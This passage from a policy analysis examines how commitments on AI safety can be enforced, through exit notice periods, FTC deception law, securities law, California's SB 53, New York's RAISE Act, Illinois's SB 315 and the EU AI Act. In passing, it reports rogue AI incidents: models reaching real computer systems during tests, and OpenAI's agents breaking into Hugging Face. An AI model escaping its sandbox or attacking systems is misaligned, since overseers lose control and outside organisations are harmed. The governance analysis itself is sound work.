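A developer can also face a penalty for keeping a commitment. The same week that Anthropic changed its policy, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until Friday to allow unrestricted military use of its models or lose its government contract. NDTV reports that officials also threatened to declare it a supply-chain risk or to invoke the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry.

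The timing doesn't show that the Pentagon caused Anthropic to drop its pledge to pause. The dispute was about limits on how customers may use the models, which are separate from that pledge. Anthropic's published reasons for dropping the pledge concern competitors.

The contract was worth up to $200 million, only about 4% of Anthropic's revenue in the first quarter. The supply-chain label could have cost Anthropic much more by stopping other defence contractors from using its products. But keeping the limits had some commercial value. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes Anthropic's red lines on military use as a way to build a reputation for responsibility.

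In the deterrence formula, a threat like this adds to g, the gain from abandoning the promise. It also complicates any plan for governments to enforce voluntary commitments, since the government that supervises one promise may want the developer to break another. A developer that would forfeit a large sum by withdrawing could at least give the government a concrete reason for refusing. If the government insisted anyway, the developer would lose something whether it complied or refused. An exit rule would therefore need to specify whether official pressure excuses a withdrawal.

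### How treaties handle exit

Treaties have long required countries to wait before leaving. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) reviews this practice to work out how countries might leave an agreement that capped the computing power used to train AI.

| Agreement | Notice required | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | The country must cite extraordinary events and inform the UN Security Council |
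| New START (nuclear weapons) | 3 months | The country must cite extraordinary events |
| Finke's proposed AI agreement | 4 months | The country must cite extraordinary events |
| START (its predecessor) | 6 months | The country must cite extraordinary events |
| Paris Agreement (climate) | 1 year | No country could give notice in the first three years |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 1 year | A country in an armed conflict stays bound until the conflict ends |
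| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 2 years | No reason required, but one country's exit ended the treaty for all |

Finke chose a four-month notice period for withdrawal by imagining that a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to match the leading members and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build. With a much longer period, the cap might still bind members after the outsider had caught up. If no outsider could plausibly develop frontier AI, Finke would not recommend a withdrawal clause at all. Four months would be fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied in 2010.

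North Korea's exit from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how a country can get around a notice period. It gave notice in 1993, then suspended its withdrawal the day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice, because it had served the rest in 1993. It cited American hostility and a resolution of the International Atomic Energy Agency as its reasons. Some states, including the United States, don't accept the withdrawal as valid and consider North Korea in violation of the treaty, but it still tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

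When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, its right to do so was much less disputed. That treaty also allowed withdrawal only in response to extraordinary events, and President Bush cited the threat from terrorists and rogue states. In both cases, the departing country was the main judge of whether its reasons were sufficient.

### Making exit costly for a developer

A notice period may work better on companies than on countries, because many of the advantages of dropping a promise are brief. In the earlier example, a developer with annual revenue of $60 billion could gain $247 million by skipping a 30-day test. If it had to give four months' notice before dropping the promise to test, running the test would be quicker than waiting out the notice. For the model that needed a year's work to pass, the same notice would cut the gain from $3 billion to about $2 billion,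 because the developer could sell it for only eight months of that year.

To prevent a repeat of North Korea's manoeuvre, a developer that cancels its notice should have to serve the full notice period if it gives notice again. Notice should also expire after a while, or every developer could give it on the first day and remain permanently free to leave.

Requiring a developer to give reasons for withdrawing a commitment places little burden on it, but makes the decision easier to criticise. A stricter rule would require evidence that a specified event had happened, such as a competitor releasing a dangerous model without safeguards. The reasons Anthropic gave in February would not have met that requirement.

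Requiring outside approval for changes would be stronger still. Anthropic must consult its trust on changes to the policy, but the trust cannot veto them. Version 3.2 did give the trust the power to approve the company's choice of external reviewers. A veto would make it harder for a developer to abandon a promise for commercial reasons, as long as those holding the veto were independent of the company. They would also need to act quickly in an emergency.

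A developer could also deposit money with a third party, much as the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company deposited £1,000, and forfeit it on exit. Because withdrawal is public, the deposit doesn't have to be larger to make up for the chance that nobody notices. In the example, a $2 billion deposit would be enough to remove the gain that remains after four months' notice.

But a deposit can backfire if secret breaches are hard to detect. Suppose the fine for a breach is $6 billion and the chance of detection is 25%. A secret breach is then worth $3 billion minus an average of $1.5 billion in fines, or $1.5 billion. Leaving openly with four months' notice is worth $2 billion, so the developer would rather leave. If leaving also means losing a $1 billion deposit, it is worth only $1 billion, less than the secret breach. The fine would then have to exceed $8 billion for the developer to prefer leaving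 openly. Regulators should be careful about making open exit less profitable than cheating, because an open exit at least tells the public that the promise no longer holds.

Obligations that continue after withdrawal avoid some of this problem. A developer might be free to leave but still have to test every model it began training under the promise, keep its records for auditors and finish correcting any earlier breach. A commitment could also delay withdrawal while an investigation is open, much as the nuclear prohibition treaty delays it while a state is in an armed conflict. None of this would be much of a burden for a developer that left in good faith.

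### When leaving should be easy

Some promises turn out to be mistakes, and a developer should be able to correct them without a large penalty. Anthropic's first policy required comprehensive tests every three months. The company later found that this schedule led its teams to favour frequent tests over better ones, and it extended the interval to six months. It had also finished one set of tests three days late. A large penalty for withdrawing the commitment would have kept the worse schedule in place, and a large penalty for breaching it would have punished a delay that Anthropic says improved the results.

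The first policy also treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive independently as a trigger for stronger safeguards. Anthropic later decided that the abilities it had described did not justify those safeguards. Outsiders might disagree, but nobody in 2023 could have known exactly which capabilities would turn out to be dangerous. If a developer can't revise a promise later, this uncertainty gives it a reason to promise less. Finke similarly argues that countries are more likely to break an agreement that leaves them no plausible way out.

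Competition can also change which choice is safer. If a reckless developer were about to release a much more dangerous model, a careful one might reduce the overall risk by continuing its own work, for example on defences against cyberattacks. Anthropic's argument for withdrawing would be much stronger in that situation than it was in February.

One compromise is to let developers change technical details immediately but require four months' notice before they weaken a central promise, such as a pledge to pause. An outside body could shorten the notice if the developer produced evidence of an emergency. Someone would have to decide which changes weaken a promise, and companies often combine such changes with improvements. Version 3.0 removed the pledge to pause but added regular risk reports, some with outside review. Whoever decides should therefore assess each promise separately, so that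 a developer can't use a new reporting requirement to offset the loss of a pledge to pause.

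## When does general law make a voluntary promise enforceable?

General law can make a voluntary promise enforceable when breaking it deceives customers or investors. In the United States, the main law on misleading customers is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue under it.

### What counts as deception

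The FTC (1983) set out three elements of deception in a policy statement that it still uses:

- **A misleading representation.** The company must have said, omitted or done something that is likely to mislead. The FTC doesn't have to show that anyone was actually misled. Its examples include failing to perform promised services.
- **A reasonable consumer.** If reasonable people could understand a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the company is liable for the false one. Small print does not necessarily rescue it. When a company addresses a specialist audience, such as doctors, the FTC takes their knowledge into account, so it would presumably expect more of a bank's technology department than of a teenager using a chatbot.
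- **Materiality.** The claim must be likely to affect what consumers buy or do. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and generally treats claims about safety the same way.

Suppose a developer's website states that an outside laboratory tests every model before release, and the developer releases one without the test. The FTC would start with a strong case because the claim is express, false and about safety, though the developer could argue that its customers care only about price and performance. The claim is also in the present tense, which avoids an argument about whether a sincere promise became false when the company later broke it.

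A promise of "robust internal controls" is harder to enforce. The FTC generally ignores puffery, meaning exaggeration that ordinary consumers don't take seriously, and honest opinions whose basis consumers understand. A developer would argue that "robust" is either puffery or opinion. But the FTC once rejected a puffery defence from a company that had called a television antenna an "electronic miracle", and an opinion can be deceptive if the company doesn't hold it. The FTC would have a strong case against a developer that advertised robust controls a week after its own auditor had told it that they didn't work. If the controls existed and experts merely disagreed about their quality, the FTC would probably lose.

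A stated goal is the hardest of the three to enforce. "We aim to have every model tested externally by 2028" does not become a lie just because the developer misses the deadline. The FTC would need evidence, probably from internal documents, that the developer never had a serious plan. Some real statements mix goals with facts. Anthropic's page listing its voluntary commitments describes how the company is "meeting and working towards" them. Outsiders can check whether it is meeting a commitment, but "working towards" one could cover almost any amount of effort.

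Deception law does little to stop a developer from openly withdrawing a promise, with a partial exception for customers who have already relied on it. In 2004 Gateway Learning, an educational company, settled FTC charges that it had promised not to share customers' data, then changed its policy and rented out data it had already collected. By analogy, a developer might have to honour a safety promise for customers who had paid for a year's access, but it could still promise less about its next model.

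Section 5 also bans unfair practices, whether or not they break a promise. The FTC must show that a practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. That would be difficult to show if a developer skipped a test but the model turned out to be harmless.

### First a remedy, then a penalty

A company that deceives its customers for the first time generally pays no fine under Section 5. The usual outcome is a consent order, a settlement that often binds the company for 20 years. Civil penalties follow if the company violates the order. The maximum, set in January 2025, is $53,088 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation. The FTC can seek penalties in a first case if a company has broken certain rules, but it has no rule on safety tests for AI models.

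Until 2021, the FTC could often recover money in a first case by asking a federal court to order repayment under Section 13(b) of the Act, which allows courts to grant injunctions. That year, in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, the Supreme Court unanimously held that Section 13(b) does not authorise repayment orders. The case involved a payday lender facing an order for about $1.3 billion.

The FTC can still obtain repayment for deception, but the process takes longer. It must first win an administrative case, then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A developer that knowingly lied about a test might have to repay what it gained, though one with a plausible excuse would probably keep the money.

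Companies can also agree to pay as part of a settlement. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes several recent cases. A media company agreed to pay $880,000 over its claims that its AI advertising service listened to people's conversations, when the service actually resold email lists. Workado had overstated the accuracy of a tool for detecting AI-written text, but it only had to stop making false or unsupported claims.

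An FTC order can harm a company even if it doesn't require a payment. In 2021 Everalbum, a photo-storage company, settled charges that it had kept photos from closed accounts after promising to delete them. It had to delete those photos and the facial-recognition models it had developed with users' images. Losing a model would harm a frontier developer much more than a modest fine would. But the FTC would struggle to justify the same remedy if a developer skipped a test it had promised to run, because the developer would not have built the model with anything it obtained by deception.

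The more basic limitation is that a remedy for deception requires a developer to be honest, not to be safe. A developer ordered to stop misrepresenting its tests could comply by running them or by deleting the claim that it does. The FTC can ask for more in a settlement. Its privacy orders often require a company to run a privacy programme and undergo outside assessments, and an order about AI could impose similar requirements for safety.

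Facebook has been through both rounds. In 2011 it settled FTC charges that it had deceived users about their privacy, for example by offering a friends-only setting that didn't keep posts from apps their friends used. It paid nothing, and the order became final in 2012. In 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had violated the order, partly through much the same practice. Facebook paid $5 billion, about 9% of its revenue for the previous year. It also had to set up an independent privacy committee on its board and have Mark Zuckerberg certify compliance every quarter. The Accord also calls for a board committee, but Facebook risked another penalty if it didn't comply.

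The size of a second-round penalty depends heavily on how the FTC counts violations. The developer in the earlier example gains $247 million by skipping a 30-day test. If it were already under an order and each day counted as one violation, the maximum penalty would be about $1.6 million. If the false claim reached a million customers and each counted as a violation, the maximum would be $53 billion. Deterring the developer at a detection probability of 25% would take about 18,600 violations, which is plausible for a widely used product. However, this would deter only a developer already under an order. For other developers, the FTC's part of p × F is close to zero, although the cost of an investigation and the prospect of 20 years of supervision still provide some deterrence.

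### Could the FTC enforce the Accord?

Four days after the first White House announcement of voluntary AI commitments, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023) argued that the FTC could enforce them. It pointed out that senior executives had publicly affirmed the promises and that some companies had repeated them on their own websites. It acknowledged that many of the commitments were vague or concerned the future, but argued that those on testing and public reporting were specific enough to enforce. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* likewise warned that a company that broke its commitments could face action under Section 5.

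Safe Harbor, a voluntary programme under which American companies promised to protect Europeans' personal data, is a good precedent. The FTC brought numerous cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply with Safe Harbor or its successor, Privacy Shield. Many of these companies had let their certification lapse but still advertised it, which anyone could check against a public list. The Accord has no such list, and compliance with it is harder to judge.

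The Accord's wording makes this worse. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, argues that the Accord lets companies define the scope of their own oversight. A company whose weak controls work as intended would therefore be keeping its promise, and the FTC would have no deception to punish.

A developer could also argue that the Accord is not advertising. The FTC's authority over deception extends only to commercial speech, which roughly means speech that promotes a product. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2016), the agency identifies commercial speech using factors from a 1988 case against the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds. That case concerned an advertisement that resembled an editorial and discussed research on smoking and heart disease. Signing a document beside the president looks more like politics than marketing. But this defence becomes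 much weaker if the developer cites the Accord in a sales presentation to hospitals.

The same problem affects the year-end deadline for hiring an external auditor, because the deadline comes from a White House statement and the FTC would need a representation by the company itself. A developer that falsely told customers in January that it had an auditor would be deceiving them, but one that admitted missing the deadline probably wouldn't violate Section 5, even though it had broken its promise.

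The FTC could therefore probably enforce any commitment in the Accord that a developer repeats to customers, as long as whether the developer kept it is a yes-or-no question. That includes a commitment to have an auditor, but not one about the quality of the audit. The Cato Institute asks whether the government would wait for a court order or settlement before imposing sanctions. Under Section 5 it would have to, but it could also use tools, such as export controls, that don't require proof of deception.

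### Would the FTC act?

The FTC's investigation of AI developers became public on 30 September 2026, the day after the companies signed the Accord. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, called it the first major American regulatory action since the reports of rogue AI incidents. An official said the inquiry was industry-wide and included Anthropic, OpenAI and the evaluator METR, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

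On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are compulsory requests for evidence. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each ran to more than 50 pages and asked for marketing materials, privacy policies, and documents on security incidents and safeguards. On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Individuals at other AI companies received similar demands, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

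By 4 November the FTC had taken no formal action against either company and had given no date for the testimony. There appears to have been no complaint or settlement by early December.

Nothing made public so far shows that the investigation concerns broken voluntary commitments. Many of the incidents harmed other organisations, which may not have bought anything because of a safety promise. But by asking for both marketing materials and records of safeguards, the FTC can compare what the companies told customers with what they did. METR has seen internal evidence about the incidents, so its involvement could help too. But its involvement might also make developers more reluctant to let evaluators see such evidence in future.

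The best evidence that the FTC might hold back is its reversal in the case of Rytr, a company that sold an AI writing tool. In 2024 the agency alleged that the tool helped users produce fake reviews, and Rytr accepted an order that banned it from offering any service for generating them. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented. In December 2025, with Ferguson as chairman, the FTC set the order aside. It concluded that the complaint had not established a violation and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation, according to Alston & Bird's *FTC Reverses Rytr Consent Order Amid Push for Federal AI Standards*.

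The reversal is only weak evidence of how the FTC would treat a developer that breaks its own promise. The FTC had never alleged that Rytr itself wrote fake reviews, only that its customers might use the tool to do so. DiResta describes the agency as now holding back from acting against AI products themselves while still acting against false claims about them. A false claim about a safety test would be in the second group. In July 2026 the FTC even proposed a policy under which AI companies could be deceiving consumers if they steer a model's answers towards undisclosed goals. That policy would treat consumers' ordinary expectations of accuracy as something close to a promise.

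There are still two reasons for caution. The AI companies in DiResta's recent examples are much smaller than the frontier developers, which can afford years of litigation. A consent order meant to bind a developer for 20 years also may not last beyond the next change of president. Rytr's order lasted only about a year, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs the FTC to review other orders and seek to change any that unduly burden innovation.

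Ferguson is hard to predict. He has promised to enforce existing law strictly, but has questioned whether AI companies are sincere in asking for safety regulation while seeking exemptions from competition law, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. His scepticism might make him keener to hold companies to their promises, or less interested in safety promises. In ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026), his predecessor, Lina Khan, calls self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure" and urges Congress to act.

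### Other ways to enforce a promise

The FTC is not the only possible enforcer, and some of the others can obtain money for a first breach.

| Route | Who can sue | What they must prove | What they can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 5 of the FTC Act | The FTC | A misleading claim that matters to reasonable consumers | An order, penalties if the company violates it, and sometimes repayment |
| State consumer law | State attorneys general and, in many states, customers | Much the same, although customers often need to show a loss | Orders, penalties for a first breach, refunds or damages |
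| Securities fraud | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and investors | An important false statement, generally made knowingly or recklessly; investors must also prove reliance and a resulting loss | Penalties and repayment for the SEC, damages for investors |
| False statements in a share offering | Investors who bought the registered shares | An important false statement in the registration document, but not intent | Damages, capped by the offer price |
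| Undertaking to a regulator | The regulator that received it | A breach of its terms | Usually a court order to comply |

**State consumer law** gives attorneys general powers much like the FTC's, often including penalties for a first violation. California's attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation, so a false safety claim that reached a million customers could in theory bring $2.5 billion in penalties, although courts can set far lower amounts. On 14 October eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. That case concerns claims about a product, but a developer that advertises its voluntary commitments could face a similar one.

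A Californian case against Nike suggests that such laws may cover statements outside ordinary advertisements. An activist sued Nike over press releases and letters defending the working conditions at its suppliers' factories, alleging that they contained false claims. In 2002 the state's highest court held that these statements counted as commercial speech. Nike later settled for $1.5 million, so no court decided whether the statements were false. California has since required private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property, which would rule out most people who are merely worried about an untested model.

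**Securities law** protects investors, who may care about a safety promise because an accident or a ban could lower the value of their shares. Vale, a Brazilian mining company, told investors that its dams were safe before one collapsed in 2019 and killed 270 people. It paid $55.9 million to settle with the SEC in 2023. Private claims can be much larger. A 5% fall in Anthropic's shares would cost shareholders about $71 billion, based on its market value at the end of November. Investors who had bought while a false statement was inflating the price could claim part of that loss.

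But investors have to show that the share price fell because the truth came out. If news of a skipped test doesn't lower the price, they have no loss to claim. The rule on share offerings is stricter on companies because investors don't have to prove intent, but Anthropic's shares ended November well above their offer price, and at that level investors suing under this rule would have no damages to recover.

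Warnings also protect a company. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that nearly a third of the 335-page filing covers risks, including the difficulty of maintaining guardrails around the company's models. The filing also discloses that four models reached real computer systems during tests, according to Almazora's *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (2026). That disclosure matters because a company can mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as only a possibility. Facebook paid the SEC $100 million in 2019 for describing the misuse of its users' data this way.

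**Undertakings to a regulator** are closest to a contract. In October 2025 OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to oppose its restructuring, because they supervise charities and a nonprofit controlled the company. In return, it made commitments to both. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint and remove the directors of the new for-profit company, and on questions of safety and security those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI also agreed to give advance notice of significant governance changes.

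OpenAI received something specific for these promises, so it can't abandon them as easily as a policy on its website. If it abolished the committee's power to halt a release, an attorney general could ask a court to restore that power without having to prove that any customer was misled. But the promises mostly concern who decides, so OpenAI would probably have kept them even if the committee properly considered a dangerous model and still allowed it to go on sale. Members of the public generally could not enforce the promises, and the attorneys general in both states are elected politicians who may have other priorities.

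## How do AI laws punish a developer that breaks its own safety framework?

Since 1 January 2026, it has been illegal in California for a large frontier developer to break its own safety framework. Unlike the FTC, the state doesn't have to prove that the developer misled anyone. California requires the developer to write, publish and follow a framework, but lets the developer decide most of its content. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in January 2027.

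The criminologist John Braithwaite proposed this idea in 1982 as "enforced self-regulation", under which each company would write its own rules and the state would punish it for breaking them. A company knows its own business better than a legislature does and can update its rules faster. But Braithwaite also wanted a regulator to approve the rules first and send back any that were too weak, which the three American laws don't require.

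### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The framework has to describe how a large developer "approaches" ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside evaluators, the security of model weights and the risks from models used internally. The topics all concern catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model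 commits without supervision, or a model that evades control.

The statute doesn't set the thresholds or require outside tests. A developer that wrote "we rarely use outside evaluators" would arguably have covered that topic. But if it writes that an outside laboratory tests every model, it has to have every model tested that way.

Large developers must also publish a report with each new model, summarising their risk assessments, the results and how much outsiders were involved. A developer that skipped a promised outside test would therefore have to disclose this, leave it out or lie. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Large developers also send confidential summaries of the risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services,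 normally every three months.

SB 53 lets a developer change its framework easily. The developer has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification, and nobody has to approve either. In the earlier example, a developer dropped its promise of outside tests on 31 May and released an untested model on 1 June. That would probably be lawful under SB 53, and the public might not learn of the change until 30 June. The developer would take a bigger risk if it told customers in the meantime that it was following the old version still on its website, because that would be false.

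Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which depends on severity and can't exceed $1 million per violation. The penalty applies when a developer fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a banned statement, fails to report a serious incident, or doesn't follow its own framework. The statute gives developers no set time to fix a violation, so a developer that runs a skipped test later can still owe the penalty. It also doesn't provide for suspending a model until the test is done.

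SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. If a Pentagon contract required something that a developer's framework prohibited, California might be unable to penalise the developer for complying.

Earlier drafts of California's law were tougher. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists late amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed whistleblower protections for contractors. According to another Assembly analysis, one draft would also have required outside audits, but only from 2030, to give a young auditing industry time to grow. The final law requires no audits.

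### New York and Illinois

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of SB 53 word for word, with some important differences. A framework has to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each of the ten topics, which gives New York a stronger case against a vague framework. Developers have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by the developers, can write rules to implement the law, including additional reporting requirements.

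The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The original act set these amounts at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A large developer also needs a current disclosure statement, which mainly identifies its owners and contacts, to develop or operate a frontier model in the state. The office can fine it $1,000 for each day the statement is missing.

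Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) is the first state law to require a yearly audit by an independent third party, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audit covers compliance with the act's framework requirements and becomes compulsory on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The act also has rules on what auditors can see and on publishing the results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The audits should make breaches more likely to be detected, since many leave no trace outside the company. The penalties match New York's, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

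### How the EU treats the Code of Practice

The EU fines companies for breaking the AI Act, whether or not they signed the Code of Practice. Article 55 of the Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which by default means those trained with more than 10^25 operations. Their providers have to evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Code turns these duties into detailed measures that signatories can cite as proof of compliance.

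A company that never signed the Code, such as Meta, has to show the European Commission that it complies by other adequate means. In guidelines published in 2025, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its own measures with the Code's, and warns that it may receive more requests for information. A company that leaves the Code is in the same position from then on, so leaving mostly brings extra paperwork and scrutiny. The Commission can still fine the company for anything it did wrong before it left.

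Breaking the Code is not an offence in itself. If a signatory skipped an external evaluation that the Code calls for, the Commission could fine it only after finding that it had failed in its duty under the Act to evaluate the model properly. The broken commitment would be good evidence of that failure, because the company had relied on the Code to show compliance. But the company could still try to prove that it had done something equally effective.

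Article 101 of the EU AI Act sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a company that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently. It can also fine a company for withholding information, refusing access to a model or ignoring a measure that the Commission has requested. In setting the amount, the Commission considers the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and must take into account commitments made under the Code of Practice.

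Article 101 of the EU AI Act doesn't specify whether a company's commitments should raise or lower its fine. Under the Commission's guidelines, they can be a reason to lower it. A lower fine seems fair for a company that tried to keep its commitments and fell short, but it would be strange to reward a company for making a promise it deliberately broke.

The Commission can also ask a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the company offers commitments during discussions with the Commission, the Commission can make them binding through a formal decision, similar to an American consent order.

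| Law | What triggers a penalty | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Audit duty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Failing to publish or submit documents, making false statements, failing to report incidents, or not following the framework | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | None | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same failures, plus a missing or false disclosure statement | Attorney general, and the new office for disclosure statements | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for disclosure statements | None | 1 January 2027 |
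| Illinois, SB 315 | Violating the act, which covers frameworks, model reports, audits and incident reports | Attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Yearly and independent, from 2028 | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Infringing the duties for general-purpose models, or obstructing the Commission | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None in the Act, though the Commission can evaluate models and the Code calls for outside evaluators | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |

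### Would these fines deter the $60 billion developer?

The developer in the earlier example gains about $247 million by skipping a 30-day test. With a 25% chance of being caught and no loss of reputation, a penalty would have to exceed about $986 million to deter it. The table applies each maximum penalty to a single violation and includes the larger amounts that California and New York dropped.

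| Maximum fine | Average cost at a 25% chance of being caught | Share of the $986 million needed |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California, and first violations in New York and Illinois) | $0.25 million | 0.1% |
| $3 million (later violations in New York and Illinois) | $0.75 million | 0.3% |
| $10 million (California's earlier draft, and New York's original maximum for a first violation) | $2.5 million | 1% |
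| $30 million (New York's original maximum for later violations) | $7.5 million | 3% |
| $1.8 billion (EU, 3% of turnover) | $450 million | 183% |

The developer takes in $1 million about every nine minutes. A fine of that size would deter it only if the expected damage to its reputation already came within $250,000 of the gain from breaking its framework. The amendments that weakened the American penalties made little difference here, since even a $30 million fine would be far too small.

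Fines matter more for smaller companies. A developer with $500 million in revenue, roughly the minimum to count as large, would gain about $2.1 million from the same early launch, so a penalty of about $8.2 million would deter it. The $10 million maximum in California's earlier draft would have been enough, but the $1 million maximum in the final law is not. A fixed maximum deters a company less as it grows, and frontier developers have grown very quickly.

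The EU's maximum fine would deter the $60 billion developer from skipping the 30-day test if the chance of being caught were above about 14%. The Commission wouldn't have to impose the full amount, because $986 million is only 1.6% of turnover. But it has had the power to impose these fines only since August, so developers can't yet tell how close to the maximum its fines will be.

Even a 3% fine would be too small to deter the developer in the case of the model that needed a year's work to pass its test. Selling that model for a year earned the developer $3 billion, so a $1.8 billion fine would leave it $1.2 billion ahead even if it were certain to be caught. The Commission's power to withdraw the model might matter more in that case, although it would affect only sales in Europe.

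A better argument for the American laws is that losing a case may hurt a company more than the fine does. A court ruling that a developer broke its own safety rules could put off hospitals, banks and government buyers, and would help investors or other regulators bring their own cases. In the deterrence formula, the law would then work mainly through R, the loss of reputation. That is plausible, but nobody has lost such a case yet, and developers could also treat a penalty this small as the price of breaking their rules, as parents did with the day-care fines.

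### How many violations is one skipped test?

SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million "per violation" but doesn't define how to count violations. California would have to penalize almost 1,000 violations to deter the $60 billion developer. New York would need about 330, because it can fine a developer up to $3 million for each violation after the first.

A skipped test would most naturally count as one violation. If the developer also publishes a report saying the test took place, that false statement is a second. An ambitious attorney general might argue that each day the untested model is on sale is a separate violation, but 30 days would still bring the total to only $30 million. New York's legislators set a daily penalty for missing disclosure statements but not for breaking a framework, which a court there could take as a sign that they didn't want daily counting for frameworks.

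Counting violations by customer or by message would greatly change the penalty. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson under general consumer law for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The rate was $1,250 per violation, and the courts had counted roughly 240,000 misleading communications. The same approach might suit false statements under SB 53, particularly if the developer repeated them in sales material. It fits a breach of the framework less well, because a developer that skips a test does so once, however many people use the model.

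Until a court decides the question, developers have to guess. An optimistic one will assume that a breach costs $1 million at most.

### The Midas Project's allegations against OpenAI

The Midas Project, the watchdog that logs changes to AI companies' policies, has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 on two occasions.

The first accusation, in February 2026, concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI had treated it as "High" for cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that the framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving its developers, for any model at that level, and that OpenAI had released this one without them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards for models that could also act on their own over long periods. It said its tests suggested GPT-5.3-Codex could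 not do this, and that it was confident it had complied with the law.

The second accusation, in September, is much simpler. In May OpenAI had published a new document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to satisfy the law. Under the framework, each new model is supposed to get a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them.

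OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit specific regulations. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "Critical" for cyber risk, the highest level. This reply is reasonable for cyber offence but weaker for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess. OpenAI may have assigned tiers privately, or a court might decide its other ratings were close enough. On the published evidence, though, the allegation looks strong, because anyone can check whether OpenAI published a tier.

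The maximum penalty under SB 53 would be small, at $3 million if each release counted as one violation or $12 million if each missing tier did.

California does not appear to have sought a penalty under SB 53 for either set of allegations by early December. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), a press release about the state's wider investigation, the California Attorney General said only that the state was monitoring the industry's compliance with California law in general.

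### Why SB 53 missed the Hugging Face attack

SB 53 has also drawn criticism for not covering the most serious incident of its first year. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the state concluded that the attack fell below the reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

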